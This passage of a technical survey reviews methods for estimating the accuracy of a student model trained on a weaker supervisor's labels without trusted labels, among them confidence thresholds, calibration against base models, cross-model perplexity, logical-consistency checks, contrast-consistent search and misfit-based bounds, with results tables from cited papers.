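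With three or more possible answers, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a student gives the three answers to one question probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and those to another 48%, 26% and 26%. It is slightly more confident on the first question, but halving the temperature makes its confidence 51% on the first and 63% on the second. This is why calibrating a classifier with many classes can change its ATC estimate.

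Besides rescaling confidence, real training changes some of the student's answers and changes confidence by different amounts on different questions. In the confidence-loss example, confidence ends up higher where the student agrees with the supervisor than where it disagrees. A threshold between these two levels would count every disagreement with the supervisor as an error, even if most were corrections. Refitting the threshold can't fix this, because the order of the questions has changed.

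### A threshold fitted to weak labels

ATC needs trusted labels to set its threshold. Suppose a team has none and uses the supervisor's weak labels instead. The student agrees with the supervisor on 85% of held-out inputs, so the team sets the threshold so that 15% of the student's confidences fall below it. On fresh questions from the same source, about 15% fall below the threshold again, so the estimated accuracy is 85%, a figure calculated without the true answers.

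Here are two students of a supervisor that is 75% accurate on yes-or-no questions.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the supervisor | 85% | 85% |
| Questions where it corrects the supervisor | 13% | 2% |
| Questions where it adds a mistake | 2% | 13% |
| Estimated accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 86% | 64% |

Difference of confidences fails in the same way, because it starts from the same 85% and average confidence does not change. Both methods rank students by how closely they imitate the supervisor. They would estimate 95% accuracy for a third student that agreed with the supervisor on 95% of questions, but its true accuracy could not exceed 80%.

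On questions from a different source, the estimate would no longer automatically be 85%. But at best it would predict how often the student agrees with the supervisor, which the team could measure directly.

Trusted labels for easier questions would fix the starting point, but the balance between wrong answers above the threshold and right answers below it could still fail on hard questions. Suppose a student gives these answers to 100 hard questions:

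| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 10 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 |

ATC estimates the student's accuracy at 75%, when it is only 65%. It picks up questions on which the student has low confidence, but misses errors that the student learned from its supervisor and makes with high confidence.

Garg and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for a simplified classifier that relies partly on a misleading cue. ATC still estimates its accuracy correctly if the cue becomes less reliable on new data and nothing else changes. Among the familiar examples where the cue misleads, the threshold already balances wrong answers above it against right answers below it, and adding more such examples keeps them balanced. The result could also apply to a supervisor's misconception, as long as the team has trusted labels for some questions where the misconception misleads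 the student.

The guarantee no longer holds if the genuine evidence also changes. ATC overestimates accuracy when the new data lacks the examples with the strongest evidence for the right answer. Moving from easy questions to hard ones could well remove those examples.

### Results on language models

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, built AEBench, a benchmark that compares 12 estimators on 10 text datasets. The main results are for one chat model, Llama-3-8B. Seven of the datasets have a fixed set of answers, and in the other three the model answers questions about a passage in its own words. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points for six of the methods:

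| Method | Needs trusted labels | Fixed answers (7 datasets) | All 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | No | 19.7 | 28.7 |
| Share of answers above a fixed 80% confidence | No | 10.2 | 25.8 |
| Average confidence after adjusting the temperature | Yes | 6.3 | 19.2 |
| ATC | Yes | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Accuracy on labelled questions from the same dataset | Yes | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Linear regression on entropy | Yes | 3.6 | 3.4 |

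The two methods that need no labels were the least accurate. Average confidence did especially badly on the free-form answers, where "confidence" is a rescaled likelihood of the whole text rather than the probability that the answer is right. Among the methods that use labels, ATC was slightly worse than assuming that the model would do as well on new questions as on labelled ones from the same dataset. The best regressions improved on that assumption by only a tenth of a point.

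Confidence is more useful when the new questions differ from the labelled ones, but the results were uneven. Llama-3-8B was 86% accurate on CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading, and 61% accurate on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. With labels for CosmosQA only, ATC estimated the model's accuracy on MMLU to within 4 points. When the new task was to spot errors in summaries, even the best method, chosen with hindsight, was off by 25 points. That is about the difference between the model's accuracies on the two tasks, so the method did no better than assuming that accuracy stayed the same.

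Variation in entropy may also help estimate accuracy. *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence* (Galyukshev and Alimova, 2026) tested 11 models in 14 language varieties, most of them Turkic. A model's entropy tended to vary more from question to question in languages it didn't know. Three predictors together explained 75% of the differences in accuracy: this variation, a measure of how the model splits up words, and the model's score in English and Russian. A baseline that used each model's average explained 44%. However, the English and Russian score came from labelled tests, and no single signal correlated with accuracy above 0.55.

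When a model's probabilities aren't available, users have to ask it how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, so average stated confidence is a risky way to rank models. Stated confidence also tends to be too high on hard questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model trained with a reward for well-calibrated confidence still overestimated its accuracy by 23 to 52 points on three hard benchmarks, but was underconfident on an easier one.

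Stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent prompts changed it enough to move answers across a threshold. Confidence can instead be estimated by sampling several answers and measuring how often they match, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does.

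### Calibrating a student without labels

A better-calibrated model can sometimes replace trusted labels. Language models are often well calibrated after pretraining but become overconfident when developers train them to be assistants. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the assistant's temperature until its probabilities on unlabelled questions resemble those of its pretrained base model.

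They fit the temperature using only questions on which the two models give the same answer. When the answers differ, the base model's confidence applies to its own answer, not the assistant's. Including these questions can make the temperature far too high. If the base model gives the assistant's answer a lower probability than random guessing would, the best-fitting temperature for that question is infinite, which makes all answers equally likely.

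On MMLU, this method reduced the calibration error of one assistant, Gemma-3-12B, from 23.7 to 8.6 points. Setting the temperature with labels reduced it to 9.8. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so reducing that error also lowers the limit on how wrong the accuracy estimate can be.

Leaving out disagreements can discard a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, found that a typical assistant and its base model disagreed on 29% of medical exam questions and 47% of mathematics questions. SupportCal includes these questions and gives more weight to those where the base model and other pretrained models gave the assistant's answer nearly as high a probability as their own. Across 12 assistants, this lowered the average calibration error on the medical questions from 6.7 to 5.1 points.

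In weak-to-strong training, the student's base model is an attractive reference because it has never seen the weak labels, so it can't have learned the supervisor's errors from them. But the student and base model disagree both where the student has learned correctly and where it has copied mistakes. A temperature chosen on questions where they agree may not suit those where they disagree. Luo, Wang and colleagues expect the base model to be less accurate than the assistant where the two disagree, because further training usually improves accuracy. Training on weak labels might not improve it. The experiments in both papers used ordinary assistants, so they don't show how well the methods would work on weakly trained students.

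The supervisor could also be the reference. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how a weaker but calibrated model can correct a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model predicts a 10% chance of some event in half of all cases and 70% in the other half, which implies that the event happens 40% of the time. If a calibrated reference always predicts 50%, the event actually happens half the time, so the stronger model must be miscalibrated. The method makes the smallest change to the stronger model's probabilities that removes the contradiction. In tests on three families of language models, it reduced calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks.

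When the models' full probabilities are available, the method can guarantee an improvement only if the two models cannot both be calibrated. Once a student has learned to reproduce its supervisor's probabilities, the two sets of probabilities no longer conflict, so the method has nothing to correct.

### Using a second model's surprise

Confidence is least useful when a model is confidently wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, try to catch such errors with a second model, the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and the method records how likely the verifier considered each token (a word or part of a word) of that answer. Cross-model perplexity summarizes the verifier's surprise:

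perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the verifier's probability for each token. A two-token answer with probabilities of 50% and 2% has a perplexity of 10, the same as if both tokens had a probability of 10%. A related measure, cross-model entropy, uses the verifier's uncertainty at each token, regardless of which token the first model wrote.

Gorbett and Jana used AUROC to measure how well these signals separate wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The verifier did not have to be much stronger than the first model. Some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families, which tend to make different confident mistakes.

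If the verifier can answer the question itself, the simpler check of whether its answer matches the student's may work better than perplexity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this check gave an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.62 for perplexity. Perplexity takes less compute because the verifier only has to read the student's answer.

When two models were almost equally accurate on trivia questions, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own entropy still reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to verifiers that share the first model's mistakes. They did not test verifiers weaker than the first model.

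A supervisor checking its own student would be weaker than the student and would share many of its mistakes. It would assign low perplexity to the errors it had taught the student, and it might assign the highest perplexity to the student's corrections. A strong model from another family that had not trained on the same weak labels would be a better verifier. Even then, perplexity only ranks answers by how suspicious they are. Turning that ranking into an accuracy estimate would require a threshold above which an answer counts as an error, and choosing that threshold again requires trusted labels.

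## Counting logical contradictions in the student's answers

Confidence reveals little about a student's confident errors, but some of those errors contradict its other answers. If a student's answers include both "a whale is a fish" and "a whale is a mammal", we know that at least one is wrong, even without a trusted label. Counting contradictions therefore gives a minimum error rate. The true rate can be much higher, because a student can also be wrong without contradicting itself, and a supervisor with a consistent false belief may teach it such errors.

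### What a contradiction proves

A consistency check uses questions whose right answers are logically related, even if nobody knows what those answers are.

| Check | Example of a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Negation | Yes to both "Is the proof valid?" and "Is the proof invalid?" |
| Paraphrase | Yes to "Is the proof valid?" but no to "Does the proof hold?" |
| Mutual exclusion | The same name is a city and an animal |
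| Subsumption | Something is a cat but not an animal |
| Transitivity | Essay A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A |
| Probability rules | A 30% chance of rain on Saturday but a 20% chance of rain at the weekend |

The number of errors is at least the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove every contradiction. If a student puts a name in three mutually exclusive categories, at least two of those answers are wrong. If it ranks essay A above B, B above C, and C above A, at least one of those comparisons is wrong. But a student that ranks all the essays in the reverse of the right order gets every comparison wrong without producing any such circle.

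For negation, we can write down the error rate. Suppose we ask a student N yes-or-no questions and, separately, the negation of each one. The correct answers to a question and its negation differ, so if the student gives the same answer to both, exactly one is wrong, and if it gives different answers, both are right or both are wrong.

Let v be the share of pairs that are contradictory and w the share in which both answers are wrong. The 2N answers then include vN errors from contradictory pairs and 2wN from consistently wrong ones, so

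error rate = v/2 + w

This equation has the same form as the one for two copies of a student, except that the opposite question replaces the second copy. The team can observe v but not w, which could be anything from 0 to 1 − v. From contradictions alone, the team can therefore conclude only that the error rate is between v/2 and 1 − v/2.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs (v) | 10% | 2% |
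| Consistently wrong pairs (w) | 5% | 25% |
| Error rate | 10% | 26% |
| Minimum proved by contradictions | 5% | 1% |
| Estimate if errors within a pair are independent | 5.3% | 1.0% |

A team that chose the student with fewer contradictions would pick B, with a selection regret of 16 points.

To turn the minimum into an estimate, the team needs an assumption about how w relates to v. If a student with error rate e erred independently on a question and its opposite, v would be 2e(1 − e), and the team could solve for e. The last row gives the resulting estimates, which are about half of A's true error rate and a small fraction of B's. Independence is least plausible for a student that has learned a false rule, because it applies the same rule to both questions.

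### Combining contradictions with agreement

In 2017 Platanios and colleagues added logical constraints to their earlier work on agreement between classifiers. Their method takes the classifiers' answers as given and looks for two unknowns, the true answers and each classifier's error rate in each category. It connects them with rules such as these:

- If a classifier is not making an error, its answer is true.
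- If a noun phrase truly belongs to one category, a classifier that puts it in a mutually exclusive category is making an error.
- If a noun phrase is truly a cat, a classifier that denies it is an animal is making an error.

The method treats these rules as soft, so each can be partly satisfied. Suppose a classifier gives "trout" a 90% probability of being a city, and the method gives the statement that a trout is a fish a truth value of 0.8. The condition of the mutual-exclusion rule then holds to the degree 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the classifier's estimated error rate for cities is 0.1, the rule falls short by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The method can reduce this shortfall by raising the estimated error rate or by lowering the truth value of the fish statement. It chooses the values that minimise the weighted total shortfall over all rules and noun phrases. This problem is convex, so any local optimum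 is also a global one. A further rule, that classifiers are usually right, helps to exclude the mirror-image solution.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets. Two came from NELL, with about 554,000 noun phrases and six classifiers, and had logical constraints. The other two repeated the 2014 tasks and had no logical constraints. The paper's error measure is a sum over classifiers, which this report gives in percentage points.

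| Data | Constraints | Best competing method | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases, 7 categories | Mutual exclusion | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Noun phrases, 11 categories | Mutual exclusion and subsumption | 29.1 | 18.0 |
| Noun phrases, 15 categories | None | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Brain scans | None | 4.0 | 3.8 |

With six classifiers, the totals in the first two rows average about 2.5 and 3 points per classifier, which fits Platanios and colleagues' claim that the estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies. The method reduced the error by more than a third on the datasets with constraints, but by only 5% to 12% on the others. This suggests the constraints helped, though the datasets also differed in other ways.

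The constraints don't solve the problem of shared errors. If all the classifiers label whales as fish and not as mammals, their answers agree and violate no constraint.

### Checking models that are stronger than their judges

Consistency checks are attractive for weak supervision because a person who can't judge an answer may still recognise a contradiction. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) showed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. It scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so the score should stay the same. Among 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A chess novice can tell that one of the two scores must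 be badly wrong, though not which one.

The number of contradictions also depends on how people look for them. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random positions with a search designed to find failures, they found up to nine times as many severe contradictions. In a model that predicts human rights violations from the facts of a case, rewording a random fact rarely changed the decision, but rewording the most influential fact reversed half of the "no violation" decisions. The value of v therefore depends on both the student and the questions, so a team should compare students on the same set of questions.

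In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. The researchers think the rate was low because each case had just a few features, so a simple rule was easy to apply. They point out that decisions made this way need not be legally correct. A student that has learned a supervisor's simple but false rule would do equally well on this kind of check.

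Fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't necessarily fix others. On forecasting questions, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of pairs. Telling the model to answer both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but large differences between its answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Fluri and colleagues also warn that passing their checks does not show that a model is free of errors.

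### Do better forecasters contradict themselves less?

Contradictions might still be useful for ranking models, even if they don't give an accuracy estimate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using forecasting questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the analysis. They applied ten consistency checks to several language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

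They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions between the forecasts if they were used as betting odds. For example, if a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning, someone can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

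The table gives the correlation between this profit and the Brier score across forecasters. A correlation near 1 means that forecasters with more contradictions made worse forecasts.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
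| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A or B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check based on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest check, predicted it fairly well on one set but correlated with it in the wrong direction on the other. Without outcomes, a team would not know which checks to trust, so combining them is safer. A second measure, which allows for random variation in the forecasts, gave higher correlations for the combined checks, 0.85 and 0.66.

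Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of these correlations. But the models' error rates on MMLU correlated at only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the consistency checks gave some information about forecasting accuracy beyond general ability. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, however, and left out those that did worse than giving every event a 50% chance. None of the models had learned forecasting from a weak supervisor, so the results don't show whether counting contradictions would rank students trained that way by accuracy.

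A model can also be consistent without being accurate. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions on particular checks, the forecasts did not reliably improve. A model that has learned a misconception can also repeat it in any wording, and the researchers cite earlier work that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

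### Consistent features that are not the truth

A more ambitious idea is to use consistency to find the truth inside the model. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, trains a small classifier called a probe on a language model's internal activations. For each question, the probe sees the activations for the question followed by "yes" and for the question followed by "no", and gives each version a probability of being true. Training minimises

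loss = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises contradictions, and the second uncertainty. If the probe found which statements the model represents as true, a team could compare the student's answers with the probe's.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the question contains the letter z, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

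The theorem does not determine which property a probe will find in practice. To test this, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but many identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

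Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency checks to have the same weakness. A capable language model can simulate the beliefs of many people, and each person's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. This is a particular problem for weak supervision, because training on weak labels teaches the student to predict what one person or model believes.

### Adding mutual predictability

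Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement. They look for labels that are consistent and that a pretrained model can also predict from one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

score = α × sum of log P(label, given its input and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

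where α sets the balance between the two parts. Labels score well on the first part if they look like examples of a single concept that the model already understands. The contradiction penalty stops the method from giving every input the same label, which would also be easy to predict.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an input, gives it the label that is most likely under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score.

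Models fine-tuned on these labels did as well as models fine-tuned on trusted labels at checking school mathematics solutions and at TruthfulQA. At telling which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with trusted labels, while five human annotators reached 60%. The annotators' labels contained no contradictions, so v in the formula above was 0 even though w was 40%. Counting contradictions would therefore have given these weak supervisors a perfect score.

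ICM's labels could serve as a provisional answer key for a student. The student's agreement with the key differs from its accuracy by at most the key's error rate, which would be about 20 points in the blog task. The team should run the search with the student's base model, because a student trained on weak labels may easily predict the supervisor's mistakes. But without trusted labels, the team wouldn't know the key's error rate.

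Mutual predictability also doesn't fully answer the objection of Farquhar and colleagues. Labels that follow the words "Banana" and "Shed" are consistent and easy to predict from one another. ICM favours concepts that are salient in the pretrained model, and the intended concept may not be among them. Wen and colleagues demonstrate this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, where ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and several related methods as ways of maximising coherence, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and proves that they succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well.

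In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods on harder data. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute. It repeatedly relabels examples using the model's own earlier labels, and had produced similarly accurate labels in previous work. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Unusual punctuation or verb tenses reduced accuracy much less.

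Canavan and colleagues asked whether political claims from a fact-checking website were true. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth. The stand-in for ICM did better on a set of online comments, where it was the only method that clearly followed the property named in the prompt rather than a more prominent one. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong training, but a character's opinion in a prompt resembles a supervisor's opinion in the labels. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed without trusted labels.

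### When supervision removes the contradictions

Whether weak supervision produces contradictions depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. For example, a supervisor with a false belief might be wrong about both questions in a quarter of all negation pairs and right about every other question. It is 75% accurate, and its labels contain no contradictions. A supervisor that errs at random on a quarter of all questions is equally accurate, but by the independence formula, 37.5% of its pairs are contradictory and only 6.25% are consistently wrong.

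A student that copied every label would have these same figures. But random mistakes tend to average out in training, so the second supervisor's student would probably make fewer errors and contradict itself less often. In that case, a falling contradiction count would indicate better accuracy. The first supervisor's student could learn the whole false belief without contradicting itself, so the count would not detect it.

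*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides some evidence for this difference. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability the models gave the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%.

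| Wrong solutions in training | 86 million parameters | 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 48.8% | 49.3% to 50.7% |

The models mildly preferred correct solutions to ones with random errors, but not to ones that followed a consistent false rule. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, by 60 to 40, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. Models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference on this data even when the errors were random. Models did prefer correct solutions to ones that followed one false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in a solution.

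Weak labels are worse in one respect, because when the supervisor is wrong, the student is usually trained only on the wrong label. But a pretrained student may have already learned the right answer. Krestnikov measured preferences between solutions, not contradictions, so his results show which errors are likely to persist after training but not how many contradictions those errors cause.

If training changes only some of a student's answers, a false belief could be easier to detect because it would contradict the student's earlier knowledge. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Ordinary chat models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad or slanted answers multiplied that number by 1.1 to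 2.3. The two least consistent models also scored 16 and 20 points lower on school mathematics after fine-tuning, so part of the effect may be general damage.

Training models on politically slanted economics answers made them contradict themselves more, but mixing in harmless data removed this effect in the few trials Graham and colleagues ran. Weak labels are a similar mixture, since usually most of them are right, so a student might learn the supervisor's mistakes without becoming noticeably inconsistent.

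The best place to look for contradictions is therefore between the answers the supervisor taught and the student's other answers on related facts. If a supervisor believes that whales are fish, its student may say that a whale is a fish and not a mammal, which passes the mutual-exclusion check. But it may still say, from its pretraining, that whales feed their young on milk. That contradiction would expose an error the simpler check misses. The test stops working once the student's other answers have changed to fit the false belief.

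## Using the student's departure from its supervisor

A student that cannot reproduce some of its supervisor's mistakes has to depart from the weak labels, and the size of the departure can show how much it has improved on its supervisor. But some departures may be new mistakes, as in the opening example. Unlike most of the estimators so far, this approach comes from research on weak-to-strong training.

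### Why the gain can equal the misfit

Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. It suits tasks where the answer is a number, such as scoring essays. A model's error is then its average squared difference from the true values, and the gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur prove that, under certain conditions,

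student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose two essays both deserve 5 points, and the supervisor gives them 3 and 9. The student cannot detect whatever made the supervisor treat them differently, so it must give both the same score. The score that best fits the weak labels is their average, 6. The supervisor's error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, the misfit is (9 + 9)/2 = 9, and the student's error is 1, which equals 10 − 9.

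The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point in space, with the average squared difference as the squared distance between two points. Let W be the weak labels, S the student and T the truth. All the predictions that the student could learn to make form a region of this space. The theorem needs three conditions:

- Convexity: the region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This holds if training changes only the model's final linear layer.
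- Realisability: the truth T lies in the region, so the student could learn to be exactly right.
- Best fit: S is the point in the region closest to W.

Under these conditions, the angle at S between the directions to W and T is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from S towards T would bring the student closer to W. Because the region is convex, that step would stay inside it, so S would not be the closest point to W. When the angle at S is at least 90 degrees, WT² is at least WS² + ST², so the supervisor's error (WT²) is at least the misfit (WS²) plus the student's error (ST²).

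In algebra, the supervisor's error expands to

avg(W − T)² = avg(W − S)² + avg(S − T)² + 2 avg[(W − S)(S − T)]

so it remains to show that the last term is not negative. Moving the student a fraction t of the way towards the truth changes its misfit by

−2t avg[(W − S)(T − S)] + t² avg(T − S)²

This change cannot be negative, because S already has the smallest possible misfit. For a very small t the second part is negligible, so avg[(W − S)(T − S)] must be zero or less. Reversing the sign of T − S gives the required result.

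The proof assumes nothing about the supervisor's mistakes, so they can be completely systematic. But the gain may be zero. For example, if the supervisor gives both essays 7 points, the student can reproduce this mistake exactly, and the misfit is 0.

### When misfit measures a loss

Now suppose the same two essays deserve 3 and 9, so that the supervisor is right. The weak labels are unchanged and the student still gives both essays 6, so its misfit is still 9. But the student's error is now 9 and the supervisor's is 0, so the student is worse than its supervisor by exactly the misfit. Only realisability has failed, because the student cannot express the true scores.

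Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations. They pretrained an eight-layer network and a two-layer network on the same kind of data, then used the smaller one to supervise the larger one on 100 new tasks. The larger network's gain in accuracy over its supervisor was almost equal to the misfit. When they swapped the two networks, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead.

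Cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each had the same effect without a swap. The larger network then learned a poorer representation than the smaller one, and its misfit again measured a loss. A team that uses misfit therefore has to know that the student represents the task better than the supervisor does, which the student's size alone doesn't establish.

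A second theorem relaxes the conditions. If the best student in the region has an error of ε, the bound gets an extra term proportional to √ε. Training on n weak labels instead of unlimited ones adds terms that shrink with the fourth root of n, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in these terms, so it shows how the bound changes with ε and n but doesn't give a team a guaranteed figure for its own student.

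### Ranking students of one supervisor

If several students have the same supervisor, the supervisor's unknown error is the same for all of them. The student with the largest misfit then has the lowest upper limit on its error, and a team can find that student without trusted labels.

This is the opposite of validation on weak labels, which ranks the student closest to the supervisor highest. Suppose that in the first example a more flexible student can tell the two essays apart. It reproduces the supervisor's scores of 3 and 9, so its misfit is 0 and its error is 10. Validation on weak labels ranks this student above the one that gives both essays 6 and has an error of 1.

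The theorem explains how fitting the weak labels and departing from them can both be good. Each student should fit the weak labels as closely as its region allows, and the remaining misfit then counts as gain. A student that has barely trained also has a large misfit, but the theorem does not count this misfit as gain, because the student is not the best fit in its region.

Stopping a student early, or training it with the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, is meant to keep it from fitting the weak labels as closely as it can. The theorem therefore doesn't cover differences in stopping point or training method, which are among the main choices a team wants to make.

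### Choosing among several supervisors

Supervisors differ in their errors, so comparing students of different supervisors requires both terms in the bound, the supervisor's error and the misfit. Charikar and colleagues suggest picking the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. Measuring the supervisor's error requires trusted labels.

They tested this rule on datasets of molecular properties such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules, and only its final layer learned from the weak labels. The eight supervisors were two-layer models of different widths, where width is the number of values a model uses to represent each part of its input. These are the averages over three ways of splitting the data:

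| Supervisor's width | ESOL: bound | ESOL: student's error | FreeSolv: bound | FreeSolv: student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 4.78 |
| 64 | −0.25 | 1.52 | 2.91 | 3.84 |
| 48 | −0.36 | 1.46 | 3.00 | 4.52 |
| 32 | −0.30 | 1.66 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 6.50 | 6.59 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 4.86 | 7.36 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 9.51 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 3.42 | 6.76 | 10.45 |

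The bound fails as an estimate of the error. Five of the 16 values are negative, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's error exceeds the bound in every row. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the extra terms of the second theorem are not negligible here.

The bound is more useful for ranking students, though still imperfect. The student with the lowest bound is the best one on ESOL and on a third dataset, Lipop. On FreeSolv, the student with the lowest bound has an error of 5.00, about 30% above the best student's 3.84. The rank correlation between bound and error, calculated from these averages, is 0.64 on ESOL, 0.57 on FreeSolv and 0.93 on Lipop.

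A simpler rule, which assumes that a wider supervisor trains a better student, does better on two of the three datasets. Its rank correlations are 0.93 on ESOL, 0.93 on FreeSolv and 0.76 on Lipop, and it needs no labels. Width was an unusually good guide here because all the supervisors had the same number of layers and the same short pretraining.

### Misfit for classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve choosing between answers rather than predicting numbers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. The geometric argument still works for them, because they obey a version of the same inequality about triangles. The family lets them cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification:

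student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − KL(student, supervisor)

The misfit is now the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Its value depends on which set comes first. Ordinary training puts the supervisor first, which penalises the student for giving too little probability to answers that are likely under the supervisor. The theorem requires training with the student first, which penalises it for giving too much probability to answers that are unlikely under the supervisor.

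Convexity is also harder to achieve. Averaging the probabilities from two standard linear classifiers generally doesn't produce another classifier of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's representation. The bound then has an extra error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

In their text experiments, GPT-2 supervised three larger models from the same family, with k = 100. On all four datasets, larger students had more misfit and a lower loss, so misfit ranked them correctly without labels. But each dataset had only three students, and ranking them by size would have given the same order. Two image models supervised by the much older AlexNet followed the same pattern.

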